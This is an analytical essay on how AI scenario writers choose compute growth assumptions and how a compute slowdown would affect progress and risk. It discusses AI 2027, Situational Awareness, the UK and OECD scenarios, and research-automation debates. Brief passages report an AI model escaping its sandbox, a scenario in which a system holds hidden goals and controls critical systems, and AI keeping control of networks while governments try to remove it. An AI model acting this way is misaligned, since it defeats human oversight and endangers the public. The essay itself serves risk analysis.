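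Governments have concentrated on models too. In August, Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) found that there was no formal agreement to slow down, although the White House had a plan to vet frontier models before wide release. At the end of November, Lotz reported growing calls for new restrictions as the balance of power in Washington was about to shift. But so far states have led AI regulation, and Congress is still debating whether federal law should override state law.

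*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes restricting how labs use compute without limiting how much they buy. Labs would log their chip use, have independent auditors check the records, and publish the results. They would then move compute from improving capabilities to serving customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities work from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They describe the estimate as rough.

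Simple arithmetic gives a similar answer. In their example, a lab uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and development. A 15% cap cuts that compute by a factor of 4.3, which a lab whose compute grows 4x a year makes up in slightly over a year. At 2.5x a year it would take 19 months, so the same cap delays the lab longer when compute is growing slowly. Once the cap is in place, capabilities compute grows as fast as before, from a lower level.

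Whether the United States could keep its lead through such a delay depends on how much Chinese labs rely on American progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. It concludes that limits on American labs' compute would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. A full year's delay, however, would erase most of even the 13-to-14-month gap if Chinese labs kept their own pace.

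None of these measures would stop chips from accumulating. If labs trained no new frontier models for a year while their compute stock grew 2.5x, the first run afterwards could be 2.5x as large as the last one before the pause, with the same share of their chips and the same length of training. The stock would grow more slowly only if a government limited purchases or construction, or if investors expected less revenue.

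## How scenario writers choose their compute assumptions

Scenario writers choose their compute figures before anyone knows how the shortages of memory, power and money will affect growth. Some extend a past trend. Others add up what suppliers can deliver, cap spending at a share of national output, or start from an outcome and work out how much compute it would need. Their growth assumptions range from under 2x to over 3x a year, and some scenarios give no number.

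### Extending a trend

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the simplest method in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He took training compute to be growing by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2x, and carried that forward from GPT-4's cluster of roughly 10,000 H100e. The largest cluster then grows tenfold every two years:

| Year | Largest training cluster | Cost | Power |
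|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 H100e | billions of dollars | 100 MW |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW |

Aschenbrenner assumed that algorithms would improve about as fast as compute grew, and that turning chatbots into agents would bring further gains. On that basis he thought AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

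The first two rows have held up well. Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100e in 2024, and Colossus 2, planned at 1.1 million H100e and 946 MW, is close to the 2026 figures. The third row looks harder to reach. Meta's Hyperion should have only 3.7 million H100e in January 2028, so a lab that wanted 10 million that year would probably have to link several sites.

A trend line alone doesn't show why growth should continue, but Aschenbrenner also examined what continuing it would require. By his figures, the world would invest about $8 trillion in AI in 2030, and AI would use as much electricity as the United States produced in 2024. He concluded that spending can rise this fast only once, and he expects progress to slow greatly if the decade ends without human-level AI. His 3.2x therefore applies to only a few years, and a writer who uses it for a scenario set in the 2030s is applying it to a period in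 which he did not expect it to hold.

### Building up from chip supply

Romeo Dean's compute forecast for AI 2027, published in April 2025, starts in the factories. It projects that the world's stock will grow from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. The yearly rate is the product of two others:

1.35 (computing power per unit of chip area) × 1.65 (chip area produced) ≈ 2.2

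The 1.35x figure is Epoch AI's historical trend, which Dean checked against the chips Nvidia had announced. He estimated that the Rubin chip would be six times as fast as an H100 but have 2.4 times the silicon, so better technology would account for only a 2.5x gain, or about 1.35x a year for three years.

The 1.65x is based on expected growth in the output of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. TSMC had announced plans to expand packaging 1.6x a year, and SK Hynix projected that demand for its memory would grow at the same rate. Dean expected both to double their output each year instead, as they had more than done in 2024. He then divided that growth rate by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make, with more layers of memory and lower yields. Logic wafers did not limit the forecast before 2028, since AI chips had used at most 3% of TSMC's relevant production in 2023. After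 2027, Dean expected them to slow chip output growth to about 1.25x a year. With chips still improving 1.35x a year, computing power would then grow only 1.7x a year.

So the best-known fast scenario assumes a fairly modest world supply of compute. In the slow case for chip factories worked out earlier, the world has about 90 million H100e at the end of 2027, not far below Dean's 100 million.

In the forecast, the leading lab's compute grows faster than the world's total because its share of that total rises from about 5% to between 15% and 20%, which gives it 15–20 million H100e. Investors fund part of this increase because they expect large revenues, and smaller buyers get crowded out. Companies also move chips from uses such as recommendation algorithms to advanced general-purpose systems, which they can do only once. Google raises the share of its AI compute used for these systems from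 about 30% to 90%, and Meta raises its share to 80%.

The forecast then sizes each training run from the same inputs. Agent-2, the fictional model that trains from April 2026 to March 2027, gets 36% of the leading lab's compute while the lab has 14% of the world's 38 million H100e:

38 million × 0.14 × 0.36 ≈ 1.9 million H100e

At 30% utilization, these chips perform 1.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year, which the forecast rounds to 2 × 10²⁸. It lists 10²⁷ FLOP for Agent-0, which finishes training in May 2025. The two rounded totals imply growth of 5x a year, but the inputs behind them imply 3.9x. Between the two runs, world compute grows 3.8x, the lab's share of it 2.3x and the length of the run 1.5x, while the fraction of the lab's compute used for training falls slightly. Together, these changes multiply training compute by 12 in 22 months.

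A twelve-month run is also longer than the 8.6 months that Epoch AI calculated as the best length, and far longer than the two months labs reportedly take now. A two-month run on the same chips would perform about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The comparison is a little unfair because the forecast also counts later rounds of training, which labs can do in stages.

Once Agent-2 is finished, the size of training runs no longer matters much. The lab gives 35% of its compute to research experiments by the end of 2027, up from 4% in 2024, and another 6% to running AI researchers. In the first quarter of 2027 that 6% is 400,000 H100e, enough to run 300,000 copies of a model with 10 trillion parameters, each producing 230 tokens a second. Over the year the lab's compute only doubles, from 7 million to 15 million H100e, while research progress goes from 4 times its normal speed to 2,000 times. Compute growth makes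 this speedup possible, but nearly all of the speedup comes from an assumption about how much AI researchers can do with the compute they have.

Dean himself separates these claims, calling the sections on world supply and on each company's share "uncertain but informed" and the section on how labs use their chips a best guess. But the claims are not completely separate, because a lab can triple its share of the world's chips only if somebody pays for them. In the forecast, the leading lab's revenue rises from $14 billion in 2025 to $140 billion in 2027 by selling AI agents that work as remote employees. The lab's 3.4x growth therefore depends on AI becoming useful quickly, much more than the world's 2.25x growth does.

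Europe 2031, a 2026 scenario about Europe's place in AI, starts from the supply forecast behind AI 2027 but lowers it. That forecast put the world's AI compute at 435 GW by 2030, while Europe 2031 expects about 370 GW by 2031, some twelve times the capacity at the start of 2026. It projects that growth will slow from 3.4x a year historically to around 2.2x now and 1.25x by 2031, mainly because the supply of ASML's lithography machines is limited. As a check, it estimates that about 700 machines in service by 2031 could make chips for 780–870 GW between 2026 and 2031, so its projection needs a little under half of that capacity. It adds that the AI Futures Project's own forthcoming work also assumes slower growth than its 2025 forecast did.

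### Capping spending at a share of output

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, asked when a developer could afford to train AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra estimated how much compute such a system might need by comparing it with living brains. Her estimates ran from about 10²⁴ FLOP, the arithmetic that one human brain does while growing up, to about 10⁴¹, for all the nervous systems in the evolution of animals. She then estimated how fast the largest affordable run would grow:

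largest affordable run = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar

She assumed that a developer would be willing to spend $1 billion on one run in 2025, and that this sum would double every two years until it reached 1% of US output. From then on it could grow only as fast as the economy, at around 3% a year. FLOP per dollar would double every two and a half years. Multiplying the two gives

1.41 × 1.32 ≈ 1.9x a year

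until spending reaches the cap in the early 2040s, and less than 1.4x a year afterwards. Her median date for transformative AI was around 2050.

The assumed starting point was good, since Grok 4's final training run would have cost about $600 million in 2025 at the prices OpenAI was paying. The assumed growth rate has looked too low so far, because the compute used in the largest training run grew 4.2x a year between GPT-3 and Grok 4.

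The cap is more useful than the growth path leading to it because it applies to any growth rate. US output is now about $33 trillion, so a 1% cap is roughly $330 billion. If training compute kept growing at its trend of 5x a year, the cost of the largest run would pass the cap in the first half of 2030. At 2.5x a year, the largest run would cost only about $16 billion in mid-2030, and the cap would not matter for a long time.

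Scenario writers usually cite precedent for choosing 1% of US output rather than 3%. This is a weak justification, because the same historical share can be used either as the most anyone would spend or as what a determined government might spend. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* uses it in the second way. It supposes that a government project combines the private sector's AI resources and invests as large a share of US output as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at their peaks. The analysis takes ample money and political support for granted so that it can concentrate on physical bottlenecks.

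The industry has already gone past 1%. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, put the largest American technology companies' 2026 spending on compute clusters at about $670 billion, or roughly 2% of US output. Cotra's cap applies to a single training run, and these clusters also serve customers, so this spending doesn't break it. But it shows that private investors will put a share of output into AI that looked like the limit for a national project a few years ago. A scenario can reasonably exceed a cap of this kind, but it needs to explain who pays and why.

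### Starting from the outcome

Governments tend to work in the other direction. They describe several different futures, then use compute as one of the reasons each came about.

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) builds five scenarios from six "critical uncertainties", such as how capable AI becomes, how secure it is and how widely people adopt it. For the first edition, in 2023, the team combined the two extremes of each of five uncertainties, which gave 32 combinations. They removed the incoherent ones, and experts chose the final five from the remaining 13. The new edition largely keeps this method and scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty. It deliberately gives no likelihoods, and the scenarios are meant to be "stretching", so that officials question what they take for granted.

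Compute has a different role in each scenario:

| Scenario | Pace of AI progress | What happens with compute |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | slows | Shortages help to slow progress after 2028 |
| Open Frontier | slows | Conflict disrupts chip supply and slows progress after 2028 |
| Augmented Growth | continues | Demand outgrows power grids and data centers, so organisations ration AI |
| Transformation Economy | continues | Only two US companies can afford the leading training runs |
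| Take-Off | accelerates | Shortages limit some uses of AI but little else |

In Take-Off, the catastrophic scenario, AI systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, and the leading system has hidden goals and control over critical systems. Automated AI research starts the acceleration, helped by further scaling of existing methods. The scenario's only statements about obstacles to adoption are that compute limits adoption somewhat and that "for the most part physical and regulatory constraints have not been an issue".

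In the annex summarising the three capability paths, compute is one cause of the slowdown on the lowest path and increasingly holds back progress on the middle one, but it isn't mentioned as a limit on the highest. A later annex lists the assumptions behind the scenarios where AI spreads widely and replaces many workers: investment in compute accelerates worldwide, and both the computing power of the chip stock and the efficiency of training keep growing exponentially. The Government Office for Science calls these assumptions highly uncertain and recommends further modelling to find the technical limits.

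The annex gives no growth rate for any of this, and "exponential" can describe very different outcomes. Starting from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, exponential growth leads to 50 million in 2030 at 1.2x a year and 20 billion at 4x a year. The one historical rate the annex quotes for training compute is also easy to misread. It says compute has grown "by more than 400%" a year since 2010, which literally means more than 5x, whereas Epoch AI's rate for notable models over that period was 4.1x.

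Compute is part of the uncertainty about capability, so planners can't vary it separately. In the Augmented Growth scenario, compute is scarce but progress continues, and no other scenario keeps everything else the same while making compute plentiful.

In the OECD paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four classes of scenario, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They drew on published research, expert interviews and trend extrapolation, with evidence up to October 2025. They could not rule out any of the four classes and did not assign them probabilities.

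When progress stalls or slows in Hobbs and colleagues' scenarios, the main cause is that existing approaches have reached fundamental limits or the easy improvements have already been made. Compute could keep growing for some time in either case. For the faster scenarios, they rely on the judgement in Epoch AI's 2024 study that training compute can stay on trend to 2030. They add that training runs this large are unprecedented and depend on investors continuing to see returns. They also expect the compute used to train models to reason, which had been growing faster than total training compute, to grow more slowly by 2026 as it approaches that total.

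Readers can work backwards from a scenario's outcome to estimate the growth it requires. In the scenario where progress continues, AI systems in 2030 can do many digital tasks that would take a professional a month, or about 170 working hours. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that they complete about half the time. The Government Office for Science gives METR's figure for February 2026 as 12 hours, which is less than four doublings short of a working month. At the seven-month doubling time that the same document cites, systems would reach that length in the middle of 2028. Even if each doubling took a year, they would reach it by about 2030. The outcome labelled as a continuation would therefore still happen if progress slowed considerably, at least for software and at a 50% success rate, which is too low for many jobs.

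These projects also share much of their evidence. The chip trend in AI 2027, the training trend in the UK annex and the 2030 ceiling in the OECD paper all come from Epoch AI's data. Europe 2031 builds on the AI Futures Project. So when several scenarios assume that compute can keep growing until 2030, their assumptions are closer to one repeated estimate than to several independent ones.

### When robots build the factories

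The AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* looks much further ahead, and its physical buildout has drawn the most objections. One reader argued that the growth requires several conditions to hold at once. Investors must keep funding it until AI earns enough to justify the spending. Grids, memory, packaging, chip factories and the machines inside them must not delay expansion for years. Robots must become reliable enough to build and run power plants, mines and factories. The last condition is partly circular, because better robots depend on better AI, which depends on the compute that fast robotic construction supplies.

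The scenario's defenders replied that the bottlenecks are real but not severe enough to prevent the growth rates in question. They considered a funding winter possible but unlikely if labs are as close as they seem to automating AI research and much office work, because revenue would keep rising. They also argued that the robots do not require a separate assumption, because anyone who believes AI research is close to full automation should also expect capable robots soon afterwards.

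A critic with experience of industrial sites disputed that last step, arguing that even folding sheet metal is a very hard problem for machine learning. The critic added that because of permits, raw materials and logistics, the first self-building factories would take years even in the most aggressive case.

Both sides have a point, but about different periods. Until the end of the decade, growth depends on memory plants and chip factories already under construction, and no advance in robotics will bring SK Hynix's new plant into operation much before 2030. After that, a scenario that runs to 2040 has time for two or more rounds of factory construction, even at today's lead times of four to five years, so fast growth in the later 2030s is hard to rule out on physical grounds. But the case for such growth depends mostly on the claim that automated research quickly leads to automated construction,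 and the evidence for that claim so far comes from software.

### The case for assuming fast growth

The worst outcomes are concentrated in scenarios where AI systems improve quickly, because developers have less time to notice that a safety method has stopped working and governments have less time to react. Suppose, for illustration, that fast growth has a 20% chance and would do ten times as much harm as slow growth. Fast growth would then account for more than 70% of the expected harm, although it is only a quarter as likely as slow growth. A planner who looked only at the central forecast would miss most of the expected harm.

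Preparation also takes time. If a dangerous capability needs 16 times today's compute, it arrives in two years if compute grows 4x a year and in four years if it grows 2x. A government that needs three years to set up a testing body, train its staff and pass a law will be ready in the slow case and a year late in the fast one. If it starts early and growth turns out to be slower, it loses some money and attention, but starting late may do far more harm.

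This is a good argument for studying the fast case, but it doesn't settle what to do about it. There is little need to estimate the probability of fast growth before adopting measures that are cheap or that help at any speed, such as better security for model weights or a register of large data centers. But that probability must be considered for measures that are expensive or hard to undo, such as a long moratorium or an emergency national project, because they would do real damage if growth turned out to be slow. The Government Office for Science suggests testing each policy against all five scenarios and giving priority to actions needed in several of them, which partly avoids the problem.

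### The case against

A fast scenario usually needs many conditions to hold at once, and readers tend to underestimate how quickly the combined probability falls as conditions are added. If money, chip supply and robots each had a 70% chance of keeping up, and the three were independent, the chance of all three keeping up would be about 34%. Readers are more likely to make this mistake with a detailed story, because each added detail makes the story more vivid even as it lowers the probability.

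The AI Futures reply about robots is the right kind of answer to this objection. If the conditions are either all met or all missed, the combined chance can be as high as 70%. But a war over Taiwan or a financial crisis would also disrupt funding, chip supply and construction in the same year. Linked conditions therefore make both a boom and a bust more likely than independent conditions would, which is a reason to examine both extremes.

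The other danger is that readers treat a scenario meant to test plans as the expected one. Many readers took AI 2027 as a prediction for the year in its title. The AI Futures Project later added a note that 2027 had been its single most likely year and that the team's median estimates were somewhat later. The most likely year can be earlier than the median when a distribution has a long tail of late dates, but the title gives only the most likely year.

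Britain's Department of Health and Social Care did something similar when it adapted the government's official scenarios for its own planning, which the Government Office for Science presents as a case study in good use. The department took high AI capability as a baseline assumption and dropped the two scenarios, out of five, in which progress slows. It argued that the question for a health service is how to deploy advanced AI and get value from it, not whether such AI will exist. But the official scenarios came without likelihoods so that nobody would treat one as the forecast, and the department had already made the faster ones its starting point. A hospital plan built on them could fail simply because AI was less useful in 2030 than the plan required.

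Leaving out probabilities may make readers more likely to mistake a demanding case for a central forecast. Readers who get no numbers supply their own, and a dramatic story is easier to remember than a dull one. Even a rough estimate, such as "we think growth this fast has a one in five chance", would make that mistake less likely.

### Three checks on an anchor

A scenario's assumptions about money, chips and power should be consistent. Its chip and electricity figures imply a number of watts per H100e, which readers can compare with the current figure. At the end of 2025, about 30 GW supplied about 20 million H100e, or 1,500 watts each. The last column of the table assumes that the efficiency of all chips in service improves 30–40% a year from that level.

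| Scenario figure | Compute | Power in the scenario | Power at recent efficiency gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, world at the end of 2027 | 100 million H100e | 62 GW | 77–89 GW |
| *Situational Awareness*, largest cluster in 2030 | 100 million H100e | 100 GW | 28–40 GW |

Dean's forecast assumes too little electricity for its chips, and Aschenbrenner's assumes too much. Aschenbrenner kept power at about 1,000 watts per H100-equivalent throughout his forecast, so his 2030 cluster looks harder to supply than it would be. Neither error invalidates the forecast it appears in, but a reader who asks only whether 100 GW is available in 2030 would reject Aschenbrenner's scenario for the wrong reason.

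The spending in Dean's forecast roughly matches the compute and power it adds. The forecast lists $1 trillion of spending in 2027, and the 60 million H100e added that year would cost $900 billion at its price of $15,000 each, including data centers. The 33 GW of added power would cost about $1.25 trillion at Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt.

The Europe 2031 projection is weaker. Europe 2031 checks its 370 GW total against lithography machines, but it places a little under 70% of that total, or roughly 255 GW, in the United States. That is well above the 150–180 GW that new American gas, solar and flexible grid capacity might provide by 2030. Adding 340 GW worldwide in six years would also cost about $13 trillion at today's prices, an average of more than $2 trillion a year. This buildout might happen, but a scenario that depends on it should include it as an explicit assumption.

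A writer should also state the conditions in enough detail that someone could notice when they fail. "Compute grows 3x a year" is too vague unless the writer also names the quantity that is growing, the starting date and who pays. AI 2027 does this unusually well. It gives yearly figures for chips, shares, costs, revenue and power, so people have been able to grade it. The UK scenarios list their conditions in words, and the chip stock would have to stop growing to contradict them.

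Finally, a slower case should stand beside the fast one, as it now does in most sets of scenarios. In the Plateau scenario from CFG, a European think tank, models run out of good data and American investment stalls, while smaller models that run locally take over the frontier. The OECD paper has two slower classes, and the UK set has two slower scenarios. The slowdown ending in AI 2027 is different because the leading lab chooses to slow down even though compute isn't scarce.

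In nearly all of these, though, the slower world differs from the fast one in many ways. Data runs out, methods stop improving, investors leave and chips become scarce, so a reader can't tell how much of the difference in danger comes from compute. A writer could isolate the effect of compute by running the same scenario twice, once with compute growing 4x a year and once with 2x, and keeping everything else the same.

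## How much a slowdown would change the risk

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a simple model to estimate how much later AI systems would manage tasks of a given length if compute growth slowed and everything else stayed the same. It does not estimate how the slowdown would affect danger. The paper measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes about half the time. This horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while compute also grew at a steady rate.

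### Why slower compute would slow progress

In the model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so slower compute growth reduces progress directly. It also reduces progress indirectly, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need chips. Each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so algorithms keep improving at a steady rate only while compute for experiments keeps growing. Over time,

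growth in algorithmic efficiency = r × growth in experimental compute

where an estimate for OpenAI puts r at about 0.95. If labs split their compute between experiments and training in constant proportions, the two effects combine:

growth in time horizon = s × (1 + r) × growth in compute

Here s, about 0.45, is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1%. Since s and r are constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon.

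These formulas measure growth in doublings per year, so halving growth of 4x a year gives 2x. A drop from 4x to 2.5x would cut the horizon's growth by about a third and lengthen its doubling time from seven months to almost eleven. The relevant compute is one lab's supply for experiments and training, which the lab could protect for a while by taking chips away from customers. If human researchers also drive algorithmic progress and their number keeps growing 1.6x a year, halving compute growth slows the horizon's growth by about 45%.

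To test whether s is constant, Whitfill and colleagues looked at two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in size but share training methods. If s is constant, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line with the same slope for both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the 30 data points, and 95% after a correction for the larger models' imbalance between parameters and training data. The evidence is limited, since it covers only two families, many of the horizons are inferred from other benchmarks, and the gains flatten somewhat for the largest models. The analysis also tests only the link from training compute to capability, so the claim that algorithms depend on compute remains an assumption.

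Whitfill and colleagues based the forecast on OpenAI's 2025 spending projections. Under those projections, OpenAI's compute grows at close to the old rate until about 2028 and then slows.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, half the time | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, half the time | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% of the time | 7 years |
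| One-week tasks, half the time, if returns to compute diminish | 7 years |

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after it begins. It may hardly delay early milestones.

Progress since then has shortened the wait for a horizon of one working month. If the 12-hour horizon of February 2026 grew half as fast as the seven-month doubling trend, it would reach that length in mid-2030, two years later than on the trend.

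### AI 2027 at a slower pace

The AI Futures Project has made a similar adjustment to its own scenario, AI 2027. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put progress on quantitative measures at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, a period the group calls takeoff. If events after the scenario's publication in April 2025 take 1/0.65 times as long, takeoff runs from late 2027 to mid-2029.

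That calculation assumes the pace stays at 65%, but the group expected training compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly. It first set its forecasting model to reproduce the stretched dates without a slowdown, then added the slowdown. This moved takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, delaying the start by roughly half a year and the end by a year, so slower growth mattered more the longer it lasted. The model leaves out AI that speeds up chip research, which would make the dates earlier.

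Compute growth was mostly on pace with the scenario, except perhaps for the largest training run, so it did not explain why the scenario was behind schedule. The amount that AI sped up research had fallen further short. The group said it was uncertain about dates mostly because it did not know how capable a given amount of compute would make AI.

The group has since moved its forecasts earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only a slight further change. On November 10, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace a lab's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. New evidence about how much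 AI was speeding up research at Anthropic prompted this revision. The February dates still show how a slowdown changes the model's output, but they are no longer the group's forecast.

### Whether software could make up for missing chips

Whitfill and colleagues' delays hold only if AI cannot speed up its own development without much new hardware, which they acknowledge their model assumes. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that it could. If AI systems do the research, better algorithms make them better researchers, so they find the next improvement sooner. Progress accelerates on existing chips as long as this effect is stronger than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate a 60% chance that such an explosion would fit more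 than three years of progress into less than one, and a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten.

The main objection is that researchers, human or artificial, have to test their ideas, and tests use compute. Economists express this with a formula in which the speed of research depends on compute K and cognitive labour L:

speed = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ measures how well one input can replace the other. If it is negative, even unlimited labour on a fixed amount of compute can speed up research only by a factor of 2^(−1/ρ):

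| ρ | Greatest possible speedup on fixed compute |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2x |
| −0.4 | 6x |
| −0.2 | 32x |
| −0.15 | about 100x |
| 0 | no limit |

Epoch AI has cited an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to about −0.4. At that value, a lab with millions of artificial researchers would work at most six times as fast as before, and it would then slow down again as new ideas became harder to find.

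Tom Davidson replies in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that such estimates apply poorly to AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed by perhaps a factor of two, whereas automation would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making workers smarter or faster. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a lab can run more experiments on a fixed number of chips.

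Davidson points out that training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips over the past ten years, so the world can run fewer experiments close to the size of the largest models, yet algorithms have kept improving. This is his reply to sceptics who say that only such experiments count and that they need more compute as models grow. It is his best argument, though it doesn't show how small an experiment can be and still be informative. He thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, and he gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute will rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

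Another possible limit is that some research cannot be done in parallel, which could delay even millions of virtual researchers, according to Epoch AI's *The future of AI*.

### What the measurements show

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well labour replaces compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years. If labs responded by using much more compute per researcher, compute and labour are probably good substitutes.

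The first calculation gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, where anything above 1 means that abundant labour can make up for scarce compute. The second uses the number of near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute and gives −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The data cannot settle the dispute, because both calculations use the same 27 observations and assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, since yearly figures don't exist.

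Experiments on the algorithms themselves give the sceptics better support. Earlier work had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed innovations from small models one at a time to measure each one's contribution. Together, the innovations they tested improved efficiency by less than 10x at that scale. Two changes whose benefits grow with compute account for 88% of the historical gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. These are the switch to the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and data.

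If future algorithms behave the same way, slower compute growth will also slow algorithmic progress, and a burst of ideas from automated researchers will bring less progress until more chips are available. But Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from models with fewer than 30 million parameters to far larger ones. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also suggest that labs found algorithms suited to large scale because they expected to keep scaling. With a fixed number of chips, labs might look for and find other kinds.

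Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong the feedback from AI to AI research must be for acceleration to sustain itself without more compute or staff. They measure capability with Epoch AI's capabilities index, which rises about 6.5 points when effective compute grows by a factor of 2.7. They also assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been growing about 3x a year. On these figures, each additional index point has to raise research productivity by at least

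1 / 6.5 ≈ 15%.

The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. Over that period, Anthropic's staff went from roughly no measurable productivity gain from Claude to reporting that it made them about four times as productive. That is a compound increase of 9% per point, which is below the threshold, and the fourfold figure is probably too high.

Still, 9% is an average over a period in which the effect was growing. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year, but one estimate they list is 10x, which would lower the threshold to about 7%. Their calculation makes a self-sustaining acceleration in early or mid-2026 look unlikely, but it is weak evidence about 2027.

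More direct evidence came on November 5, when METR published the results of an investigation inside Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. They concluded that progress there, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was about twice as fast as in previous years, with a plausible range of 1.3x to 3x. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues derive a 1.7x speedup due to AI, reached five months earlier than the AI 2027 scenario projected.

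A speedup of that size could offset a considerable slowdown in compute. If a lab's compute growth fell from 4x to 2.5x a year, Whitfill and colleagues' model implies that progress would slow to 66% of its former pace, and a 1.7-fold speedup would make it slightly faster than before. But this calculation overstates the benefit, because AI systems that do research also need chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. With fewer new chips, a lab would have to choose between running more agents and running more experiments.

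According to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the report's analysis of bottlenecks, the part most relevant to the dispute over compute. Progress at twice the usual pace is also not necessarily self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that progress can be fast without amplifying itself, and that self-amplification can begin before anyone sees an acceleration.

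In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that test scores are weak evidence about real research. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google showing that AI manages much shorter tasks in everyday work than on benchmarks. In OpenAI's data, the length of real-world tasks that AI can complete at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than AI 2027 or METR's trend would predict. Fast progress on benchmarks and slower progress in everyday work can both be true if AI is improving fastest at tasks with easily checked answers, the kind of narrow acceleration Cunningham and colleagues consider most likely in the near term.

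On balance, the evidence supports a substantial AI speedup at one lab but doesn't show that it can continue without new chips. Planners therefore shouldn't count on slower compute growth to delay automated research by several years, or assume that chips no longer matter.

### Which risks need further growth

The effect of a slowdown depends on how far the capabilities needed for a catastrophe exceed those of current AI. Scenarios in which automated research leads to superintelligence and loss of control require systems much more capable than today's. Slower compute growth could delay these scenarios by years if compute limits research, and the most extreme ones longest, but it might delay them by only months if software progress can make up the difference.

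People can misuse existing models without any further growth in compute. In its February review, the AI Futures Project judged that AI was already very strong at helping people hack, though it was unclear how well AI could attack on its own. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had moved some models to the risk levels at which they apply stricter safeguards against biological weapons. Whether anyone causes a disaster with such systems depends on who has access, how well the safeguards work and how quickly defenders repair their software. None of this would change if the record for training compute stopped rising. More chips would still enter service, so attackers with access could run more copies of the models.

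Near-term warnings also depend little on compute growth. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Mother Jones points out that this is an extreme view even among people who work on AI safety. Evidence about chip factories can't do much to refute it, because after six months of growth at 2.5x a year instead of 4x, a lab would have only about a fifth less compute.

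A slowdown would have an intermediate effect on the risk of cyberattacks by AI systems acting without instructions. An OpenAI model had already escaped its sandbox by August 2026, so a serious incident doesn't require years of scaling. An AI would probably need more capability to keep control of large computer networks while governments tried to remove it, and slower growth could delay that capability.

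### How a capability spreads while the frontier slows

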